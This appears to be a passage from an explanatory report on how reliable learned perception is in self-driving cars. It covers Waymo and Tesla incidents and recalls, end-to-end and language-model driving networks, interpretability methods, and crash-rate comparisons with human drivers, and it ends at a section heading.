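Waymo's vehicles began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the documents for recall 26E086000 list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. This recall and the one over hand signals each appear to cover the entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

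California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two incidents that led to the ban. Three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo dated three incidents to 9 November, but it is unclear whether these are separate from the incident involving three cars on 5 November.

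The department noted that the new incidents followed an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets but continued tests with specialists behind the wheel. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology. Waymo had not yet announced a software fix for the closed lanes when it filed the recall.

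The recurrence shows that the first repair was insufficient, at least for the range of closures the fleet encountered. As with Tesla's visibility crashes, we cannot calculate a failure rate because there is no public count of successes.

### What the recalls reveal about the part that failed

Some earlier recalls are more informative. Waymo announced its first in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two trucks were facing different directions. Both cars had detected something in the road, so the failure was in prediction, as in Tempe.

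Another car hit a telephone pole in Phoenix in May 2024. Waymo said that the software had given the pole too low a damage score, underestimating the harm from hitting it, and that the map lacked the hard edge of the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists the software and map versions that Waymo replaced. Both faults could have occurred even if the network had identified the pole correctly.

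Failed detection seems a more likely explanation for at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* says that the software sometimes failed to detect them. With flooded roads, a car could detect the hazard but still respond inadequately. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that a flood in San Antonio swept away an unoccupied robotaxi.

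Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras. Even when a filing describes a failure to recognise something, it rarely identifies whether the fault lay in a camera network, a lidar network, an outdated map or the code that combines them. These cases are good evidence that the complete system failed to act on relevant information, but weak evidence about its learned visual features. They also provide little evidence of how often Waymo's cars crash overall, which requires road-safety statistics.

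### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, says she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She then ran or walked quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it, into the robotaxi's lane. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. NHTSA's account differs in describing the SUV as double-parked.

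Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. Waymo also says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. If both impact speeds are right, the car hit her with more than 80% less energy than that driver would have. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's report to the regulator, which lists 6 miles an hour. The NTSB has confirmed the speed of 17 miles an hour before braking but has not published an impact speed.

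She had got out on the far side of the queue, so a longer memory would have helped only if the car had seen her earlier. Otherwise, the system had to infer from the setting that a child might appear. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby.

A small difference in speed could have mattered. For constant braking,

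final speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance

so a car that brakes equally hard over the same distance can stop from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 miles an hour. This uses Waymo's figures and assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car. The limit where the car hit her was 25 miles an hour, but a 15-mile-an-hour school zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. Waymo's comparison with a human driver concerns the reaction after she appeared, while NHTSA is also investigating the choice of speed before that. Both federal investigations began in January, and neither agency had announced a finding by late November.

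## What changes when one network goes from camera images to driving commands?

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash step by step because Uber's software gave each object a label and a predicted path. Whatever an end-to-end driving network computes about a pedestrian between the camera image and the driving command may be only unlabelled numbers.

### Steering learned from human drivers

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a convolutional network that steers a car using a single forward-facing camera. Their group at the chip maker NVIDIA recorded about 72 hours of people driving and paired each image with the driver's steering at that moment. They expressed steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres is 0.02 and a straight road is 0. Training adjusted the network's 250,000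 weights to minimise

E = (1/N) · Σ (s_i − 1/r_i)²

where s_i is the network's output for image i and N is the number of images. Nobody labelled lanes, kerbs or cars.

Recordings of competent driving rarely show a car recovering from a mistake, so a network trained only on them slowly drifts off the road. The NVIDIA group added cameras to the left and right of the central one to record the road from off-centre positions. They also warped the images to simulate further shifts and rotations. For each of these images, the network was trained to produce the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, so it distorted cars and poles.

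On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the group assumed for its simulated drives, the human driver took over about 12 times an hour. The simulator counted a takeover only when the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane. The network controlled only the steering, so it could not brake.

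When the group gave the network a picture of an unpaved road, the activity of its first two layers clearly showed the road's outline. A picture of a forest without a road produced mostly noise. Training on steering alone can therefore teach a network to respond to a useful boundary. However, two pictures are limited evidence, and they do not show that the network used this response to steer.

### What joint training gains and loses

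Engineers usually train the detector in a modular system to draw accurate boxes, but a better score for boxes need not make the car drive better. Bojarski and colleagues argue that people choose intermediate targets such as lane markings because they are easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. Joint training sends the driving error back through the whole network instead. If w is a weight in an early layer, h a feature that depends on it and s the steering, then the contribution through that feature is

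∂E/∂s · ∂s/∂h · ∂h/∂w

The middle factor is near zero for features that hardly affect the steering, so training concentrates on those that do.

Hand-designed interfaces between stages can also fail to pass on crucial information, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), which describes a later version of the network that outputs a path. For instance, a box labelled "pedestrian" does not record whether the person is looking at the car or at a phone.

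A pedestrian who stays on the pavement rarely changes how anyone steers, so learning to represent her before she steps into the road does little to reduce the network's training error.

Matching human drivers is also a different goal from driving safely. Suppose half the drivers pass a fallen branch on the left, steering at 1/r = −0.02, and half pass it on the right, at 1/r = +0.02. The output that minimises the squared error is the average, 0, which steers straight into the branch. Many later networks avoid this by outputting several possible paths, as pedestrian predictors do.

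Errors are also harder to locate. The 2016 network has five convolutional layers meant to extract features and three layers meant to steer, but Bojarski and colleagues note that joint training makes it impossible to separate the two functions cleanly. If the car swerves at a shadow, engineers cannot check whether the network mistook it for an object or recognised the shadow but steered badly. They can add images of shadows and retrain the network, but this also changes weights used in other scenes.

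### Keeping an object list inside the network

Some designs train the stages together but keep outputs that people can check. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes an early compromise by Chen and colleagues, in which a network first estimates a few readable quantities, such as the distance to surrounding cars, instead of going directly from pixels to actions.

UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), keeps much more of the modular structure. It combines images from several cameras into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. One stage uses the grid to detect and track objects, representing each as a vector, and another maps lanes and other parts of the road. Later stages predict how the objects will move and which areas they will occupy, and a planner then chooses a path. Hu and colleagues trained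 the tracking and mapping stages first, then the whole network together.

On the nuScenes dataset, UniAD's planned positions over three seconds were on average 1.03 metres from the human driver's, compared with 2.11 metres for ST-P3, an earlier camera-based network. The share of planned paths that led to a collision was 0.31% for UniAD and 0.71% for ST-P3.

Comparing UniAD's boxes and predicted motions with the real scene helps engineers locate errors. However, the planner receives vectors, not the boxes, so a correct box around a pedestrian does not prove that the planned path accounts for her.

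The nuScenes test is also weak evidence of good driving, because it compares planned paths with a recording and the network never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues found that the car drives straight ahead in about three-quarters of the dataset, and that a simple network could achieve comparable scores using the car's own motion and no camera images. A low average error on this test does not necessarily mean that a network recognises objects well.

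### Language models that plan a path

Another design starts with a language model that already handles images. EMMA, which Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo presented in 2024, is based on Google's Gemini. It receives camera images and text that gives the route instruction and the car's recent motion. It outputs a path as coordinates written in ordinary text. With a different prompt, the same model can list objects or describe the layout of the road.

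The Waymo researchers also trained EMMA to write out its reasons before predicting the car's path. It describes the scene, lists the important objects with their positions and what they are doing, and states a decision such as slowing down. This improved its planning by up to 6.7%. But EMMA could process only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation.

In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a more structured successor. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly, and outputs both objects and learned features. Another part, trained using Gemini, handles unusual scenes that need more interpretation. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths, which a separate layer checks. Engineers can inspect the objects, while the parts still pass learned features to each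 other.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) outputs both a path, produced by a separate decoder, and a reason for it, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane. NVIDIA reports that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. Agreement between the reason and the path increased by 37% after a later stage of training rewarded it.

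### Copying the wrong cue

A network that learns by imitation can pick up signs that accompany a driver's action instead of its causes. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine illustrate this with a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the camera records a one-minute drive at ten frames a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds because a pedestrian is crossing. If the light lags the pedal by one frame, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in only two of the 600 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.7% of the time.

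If a network has learned to brake only when the car's brake indicator light is on, it will never brake when it drives the car, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed. A pedestrian's shape may be visible to the camera and even present in the network's features, but the network does not use it to brake. The network would drive better with the light covered, even though it would have less information.

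De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in video games and simulated control tasks, not in cars. In the games, they displayed the player's previous action on the screen. In a recording, that action is a strong clue to the next one, yet the imitating networks performed worse when they could see it.

Their remedy was to train one network to act with different sets of inputs hidden. If the pedestrian and the light are the only inputs, the network could use both, either one, or neither. Recordings alone cannot show which of these four sets contains the real causes. They found a suitable set by letting the network act and measuring how well it did, or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. For a car, the trial runs would have to happen in a simulator or under close supervision.

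The car's speed can be a misleading cue as well. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla and colleagues describe networks that stop and then fail to start again. In most recorded frames of a stopped car, the driver keeps it stopped, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, even after a light turns green. They reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to learn visual cues related to movement.

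Waymo researchers used a simpler remedy for ChauffeurNet (2018), a network that plans from a map-like picture of the scene. They removed the car's past positions from half the training examples so that the network could not rely on continuing the car's recent motion. NVIDIA's 2016 network received single images, so it avoided this shortcut but could not measure how fast another car was moving.

### Highlighting the pixels that matter

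Researchers have tried to check which cues a driving network uses by highlighting parts of its input. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, developed such a method for NVIDIA's network, by then called PilotNet. They averaged the outputs of all the filters in each convolutional layer to make one map per layer. Starting at the top layer, they then enlarged each result to the size of the map below and multiplied the two:

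M_l = A_l × enlarge(M_l+1)

where A_l is the averaged map of layer l and M_l is the resulting mask. A place in the image is bright in the final mask only if the corresponding places are active in every layer.

The masks highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. They highlighted parked cars on a road without lane markings, and roadside grass elsewhere. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the researchers knew, the training data included no vehicles of that kind.

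The calculation behind these pictures, which make the network's behaviour look sensible, leaves out the three layers that turn features into steering. If engineers reversed the sign of the final layer's weights and offset, the car would steer the opposite way but the mask would not change. A bright area shows activity in the convolutional layers, and that activity may not affect the steering.

The researchers therefore also tested how the highlighted regions affect steering, which gives far better evidence than the masks alone. In 200 images, they shifted the highlighted regions sideways and left the rest in place, then shifted only the background. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

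The experiment does not show exactly which objects mattered, because the researchers widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels before moving them. They needed this margin because, with the network's filter sizes, each unit in the top convolutional layer draws on a square of 61 by 61 pixels, or 30 on each side of its centre. But the network's input is only 66 pixels tall, so the widened region around a car could cover nearly the full height of the image and include the road edge beside it. The reported results are also medians, which could hide rare images in which the network used the wrong cue.

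Some other highlighting methods depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, so the networks could no longer classify images. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps, because they mainly traced edges in the image. Since people expect a pedestrian's outline to matter, a map that highlights it can look convincing even if the network has learned nothing about pedestrians.

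### Whether a stated reason depends on the image

A sentence such as "I am slowing for the cyclist" is easier to understand than a highlighted image, but a language model can produce a plausible reason without using the camera image. For example, the question it is asked may mention a cyclist, and slowing down is usually a sensible answer.

DriveBench (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with clear images, with images corrupted in 15 ways, and with no images. Its 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs cover perception, prediction, planning and the car's behaviour. The models often gave plausible answers even when the visual evidence was missing, drawing on general knowledge and hints in the questions.

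A high score can overstate how well a model understands images. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly with images and 66% without them, having the images adds only four percentage points to its score. Common scoring methods can also reward an answer for resembling the expected wording even if it places a cyclist on the wrong side of the road.

DriveBench concerns answers to questions, while *More Than Meets the Eye? Uncovering the Reasoning-Planning Disconnect in Training Vision-Language Driving Models* (2025) tested whether the reasons that driving language models give affect the paths they plan. Removing the car's own motion and route information made planning much worse, but removing the written reasoning made little difference. In these models, the planned path apparently depended only weakly on the stated reasons.

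Alpamayo-R1 is trained to make its stated reasons and paths agree, which addresses part of this problem, since a path that contradicts its stated reason is clearly a fault. But agreement does not show that the reason produced the path. A model could slow the car because the vehicle ahead is slowing, yet output a description of a nearby cyclist. The description and the path would agree, but the car might not slow for the same cyclist with no vehicle ahead. Engineers could test this by removing the cyclist and the vehicle ahead from the image, one at a time, and checking which removal changes the path.

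### Changing features inside the network

Researchers can also change a network's internal features directly. In *Words in Motion* (2024), Tas and Wagner studied transformers that predict how road users will move. Probes could read properties such as speed and direction from the networks' internal vectors. The researchers then compared the vectors for opposite cases, such as fast and slow vehicles, to find a direction v that represents the difference. They changed a vector h during prediction with

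h′ = h + α·v

where α sets the size and sign of the change. The edits altered the predicted paths in the intended way and mostly kept them physically feasible. Refining the directions with sparse autoencoders made the paths respond more evenly as α increased.

Changing the features changes the output, which is good evidence that the networks use them. However, these networks receive maps and the past positions of road users, which another system has extracted from sensor data. The experiment shows that researchers can find and edit a feature for motion in a driving system, but not that a network that works from camera images has a reliable feature for a pedestrian.

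### Tesla's version 15

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to early users on 21 November 2026 and calls it an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". The release notes, which Teslarati reproduces, describe a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into features. Tesla says it trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its robotaxis and its Optimus humanoid robot. It claims the encoder improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25.

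According to the notes, a single generated view also replaces "all of the explicit model signals" in the display. The earlier display showed objects the network had recognised, according to Auto.cz's *Tesla ukazuje, co její jízdní asistent plánuje udělat*. The new one, Reality View, is an artificial picture of the street from above the car, with the planned route drawn in. It is unclear from the notes whether the driving network still produces a list of objects internally.

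Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026), based on posts by Elon Musk, describes an encoder that supplies features to a driving model with about 3 billion weights and to a separate model with about 1 billion weights that generates the picture. The picture model adds noise to its previous image, then removes the noise using newer camera features. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) says instead that the driving model itself generates the picture. Musk's more detailed account supports the two-model version.

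If there are two models, the display cannot show which objects the driving model takes into account. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor* notes that the car may have detected an object missing from the screen. A pedestrian on the screen may also have no effect on the planned path. The picture lags slightly behind the road, and TecnoAndroid's *Tesla FSD v15* reports that kerbs and lane lines sometimes warp or shift. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (2026) says that even Tesla owners are confused about which objects the car detects. Still, a driver who sees the car's planned path on the display may be able to stop an unwanted manoeuvre sooner.

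Tesla has not published the data behind the 25-fold claim, the starting rate or a definition of a critical intervention. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports Electrek's estimate that the claim would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which would put the previous version at about 2,000. Playtech's *Tesla spune că noul FSD vede mai bine gropile și indicatoarele* points out that even a correct figure would not mean that crash risk is 25 times lower.

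Changes in how people report interventions could also affect the rate. Version 14 asked drivers to choose a reason after each takeover, and Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) says many were so annoyed by the menu that they always chose "Critical". Version 15 removes the menu. If drivers had marked 50 takeovers as critical but only two were dangerous, counting only those two would improve the rate 25-fold without any change in the driving. It is not known whether Tesla used these answers in its calculation.

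According to the release notes, version 15 also monitors drivers' attention less strictly in its faster driving modes. Drivers who watch the road less may intervene less often, even when the car makes a mistake.

No independent test large enough to check Tesla's claim for version 15 had appeared by early December 2026. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a drive of about 25 minutes by Sawyer Merritt, who found the car more cautious around pedestrians than version 14. In a car park, it braked for someone running across its path before he had noticed them. This is encouraging, but a drive of this length might cover ten miles. If the previous version needed a critical intervention every 2,000 miles, it would also complete such a drive without one about 99.5% of the time. A three-day Belgian test of version 14.2.2.6, reported by TecnoAndroid, found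 that the car exceeded a 30 km/h limit more than half the time on some roads.

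## What do road safety records show about learned perception?

The strongest evidence that learned perception can work on public roads comes from driverless fleets, because researchers can count their crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. Waymo publishes the largest such record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These cars rely on trained networks to interpret sensor data, so frequent serious crashes would be strong evidence against such networks.

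### Matching people and cars

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower figure as the benchmark would make a driverless fleet look much worse than it is.

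People drive more in quiet districts than a taxi fleet does, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars go:

benchmark = Σ_a m_a · r_a

where m_a is the share of Waymo's miles in area a and r_a is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3.2. For a fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the benchmark is 6.2. If that fleet has 3.1 crashes per million miles, it is 3% below the plain average but 50% below the weighted one.

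The table gives Waymo's results for 271.3 million miles. The pedestrian and cyclist rates and all the intervals are calculated from Waymo's published figures, treating the human rate as exact.

| Crashes with | Waymo's crashes | Expected at human rate | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
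| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.026 | 0.34 | 93% (84–97%) |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 86% (74–94%) |

The intervals account for chance. A fleet that has three serious crashes might average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Even 8.8 is only 15% of 58, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The count of three could still rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

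The benchmark for all injuries includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be large, at 74%.

Researchers at Waymo published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87–99%). They also found statistically significant reductions in crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

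### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Because companies had to report even minor scrapes that human drivers often leave unreported, the researchers read each incident description and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60–75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68–89%).

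These judgements are subjective, but only very large errors in them would reverse the result. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce 203 reportable crashes. To match that rate, more than half of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents would have had to be serious enough to report, but the researchers put the share at 17%.

However, the two benchmarks differ greatly. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and average over the whole urban area, including its suburbs.

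Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers (interval 0.38 to 3.69), and one with a pedestrian, 0.24 times the human rate (interval 0.03 to 1.69). These are too few crashes to show whether Waymo's rates differ from those of human drivers.

Applying their human rates to Waymo's longer record gives a rough test of how much the benchmark matters. At those rates, human drivers would have about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had seven crashes with pedestrians, about 69% fewer (interval 37–88%). It had nine with cyclists, about a third fewer, but that difference could easily be chance. The advantage for pedestrians therefore holds under a much less favourable benchmark, while the advantage for cyclists depends on Waymo's weighting and corrections. Those adjustments are reasonable, since there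 are more cyclists downtown than in the suburbs, but their size is hard to check.

### What the averages leave out

Human crash rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An automated car can have a lower crash rate without detecting objects better than an attentive person, because it monitors the road constantly. Teoh and colleagues point out that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

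Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Car age therefore explains little of the gap, although Waymo carried out the study jointly with the insurer Swiss Re.

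Empty cars also lower the injury rate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. But an empty car can still injure a pedestrian, and its airbags still inflate. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, about the same as the reduction it reports in injuries.

Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026), and Waymo notes that its cities have little snow. Nearly half of the crashes Teoh and colleagues attributed to driverless Waymos happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slower roads probably make crashes milder, but nobody has the data needed to correct for this, which is how many miles people drive on roads with each speed limit.

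Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's report that company safety figures can serve as publicity and understate unusual failures. The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes injured nobody, so those incidents don't raise an injury rate, even though the system misjudged a situation in which people could have been hurt.

The types of crash that remain are more informative about perception. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, but it had 88. Rear-end crashes made up about 17% of the human benchmark but 48% of Waymo's total. In Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample, the Waymo was in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

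*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it can include other driverless operators. Its results agree with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. A system that often overlooked vehicles ahead or crossing its path would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the planner could also produce it by keeping a long following distance and obeying traffic lights.

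### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles give an imprecise answer. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of none in n miles is exp(−λn). The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 0.05:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher.

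Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the required 275 million. The fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June, so it probably passed that distance in July. However, the calculation applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. If one of its three serious crashes was fatal, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. If two were fatal, it rises to 578 million.

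The comparison also depends on the benchmark. The figure of 1.09 is based on deaths on all American roads, while Waymo counts the crashes its cars are involved in on city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. Driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show a rate below that. With one fatal crash in its 271.3 million miles, Waymo would still have an upper bound of only 1.7. A second would raise the bound to 2.3, above the human rate.

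Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car in the reports up to the end of 2024. This is weak evidence that driverless cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, because at the human rate we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of none.

### Old miles and new software

These calculations treat the 271 million miles as if one unchanged system had driven them all. Waymo has changed its cars' software and hardware many times, and a retrained network may fail in scenes that an earlier version handled well. Miles driven by an earlier version are evidence about a newer one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

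Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by software release would leave too few for precise comparisons. Suppose a new version has driven 10 million miles, which would take about two and a half weeks at the fleet's pace last spring. At the human rate it would have had 38 injury crashes, compared with about seven at Waymo's usual rate, so a severe decline in safety would soon be apparent. But at the human rate it would have had only 2.1 serious-injury crashes on average, so a version no better than people would have none 12% of the time. A record without deaths would rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

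The long record is better evidence about how Waymo develops its software. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, similar to the 68% they found themselves. Waymo has therefore updated its software many times over the years without an obvious loss of safety. This suggests that its latest update is probably safe too, but miles driven before that update cannot confirm it.

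### Supervised driving

Tesla has published figures that compare the distance between crashes when its driver assistance is in use with the distance for American drivers in general. Assisted driving may have a better figure mainly because more of it is on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on city streets, and the assistance changes neither rate. If 90% of assisted miles but only 40% of other miles are on freeways, the overall rates are 1.3 and 2.8 crashes per million miles, so the software would appear to prevent more than half of all crashes.

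Human supervision hides errors as well. Every 10,000 miles, a system might make one mistake that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. If the driver corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, the car crashes once every million miles. Without a driver, it would crash a hundred times as often. Drivers can also switch the system off when the road looks difficult, so the hardest miles may count as manual driving.

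*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that automated test cars with a safety driver in San Francisco crashed at a rate similar to that of human drivers. That rate measures the software and the safety driver together, so it doesn't show how safe the software is alone. Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions has the same weakness.

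Federal crash reports cannot easily show how reliable learned perception is. The rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions for driverless cars had redactions, and that some were blank. The same rules cover supervised systems, and the regulator is also concerned that Tesla crashes are under-reported. Without a full description, a researcher often can't tell whether the car failed to detect something or the driver took over too late.

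### From the fleet to the network

A crash record measures how often errors end in harm, so very different networks can produce the same record. If a camera network overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 and the car's other safeguards fail in one of every 100 such cases, the car fails to respond to one pedestrian in 100,000. A camera network with no other safeguards would match that rate only if it overlooked just one pedestrian in 100,000 itself.

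Waymo's safeguards include lidar, radar, detailed maps, limits on where the cars go, and staff who can advise a car remotely. The safety record does not show how much each of these contributes. It is therefore weak evidence that a car relying on cameras alone would be safe, or that Waymo's own camera network would be safe without the rest of the system.

The record does put an upper limit on how often perception errors injure pedestrians in the conditions where Waymo operates. There were seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, and the upper end of the 95% interval for that count is 14.4, or about one crash every 19 million miles. Even if perception errors caused all of these crashes, they would injure pedestrians no more often than that. This is strong evidence that learned perception can be part of a system that injures few pedestrians.

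Combining learned perception with lidar and radar is not sufficient to ensure safety. Cruise, another driverless taxi company, used this combination and stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Chen and Shladover's comparison included only about 750,000 driverless Cruise miles, far too few to compare rates of serious injury.

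## Can learned perception be shown reliable before it is deployed?

Crash statistics become available only after a fleet has driven millions of miles, and by then its software has usually changed. Engineers who write software for brakes or aircraft controls check it before deployment. They write down what the software must do, test each requirement and review the code against those requirements. Sometimes they also prove that the code meets its specification. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) gives the examples of a C compiler and an operating-system kernel, both with machine-checked proofs.

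### No specification of a pedestrian

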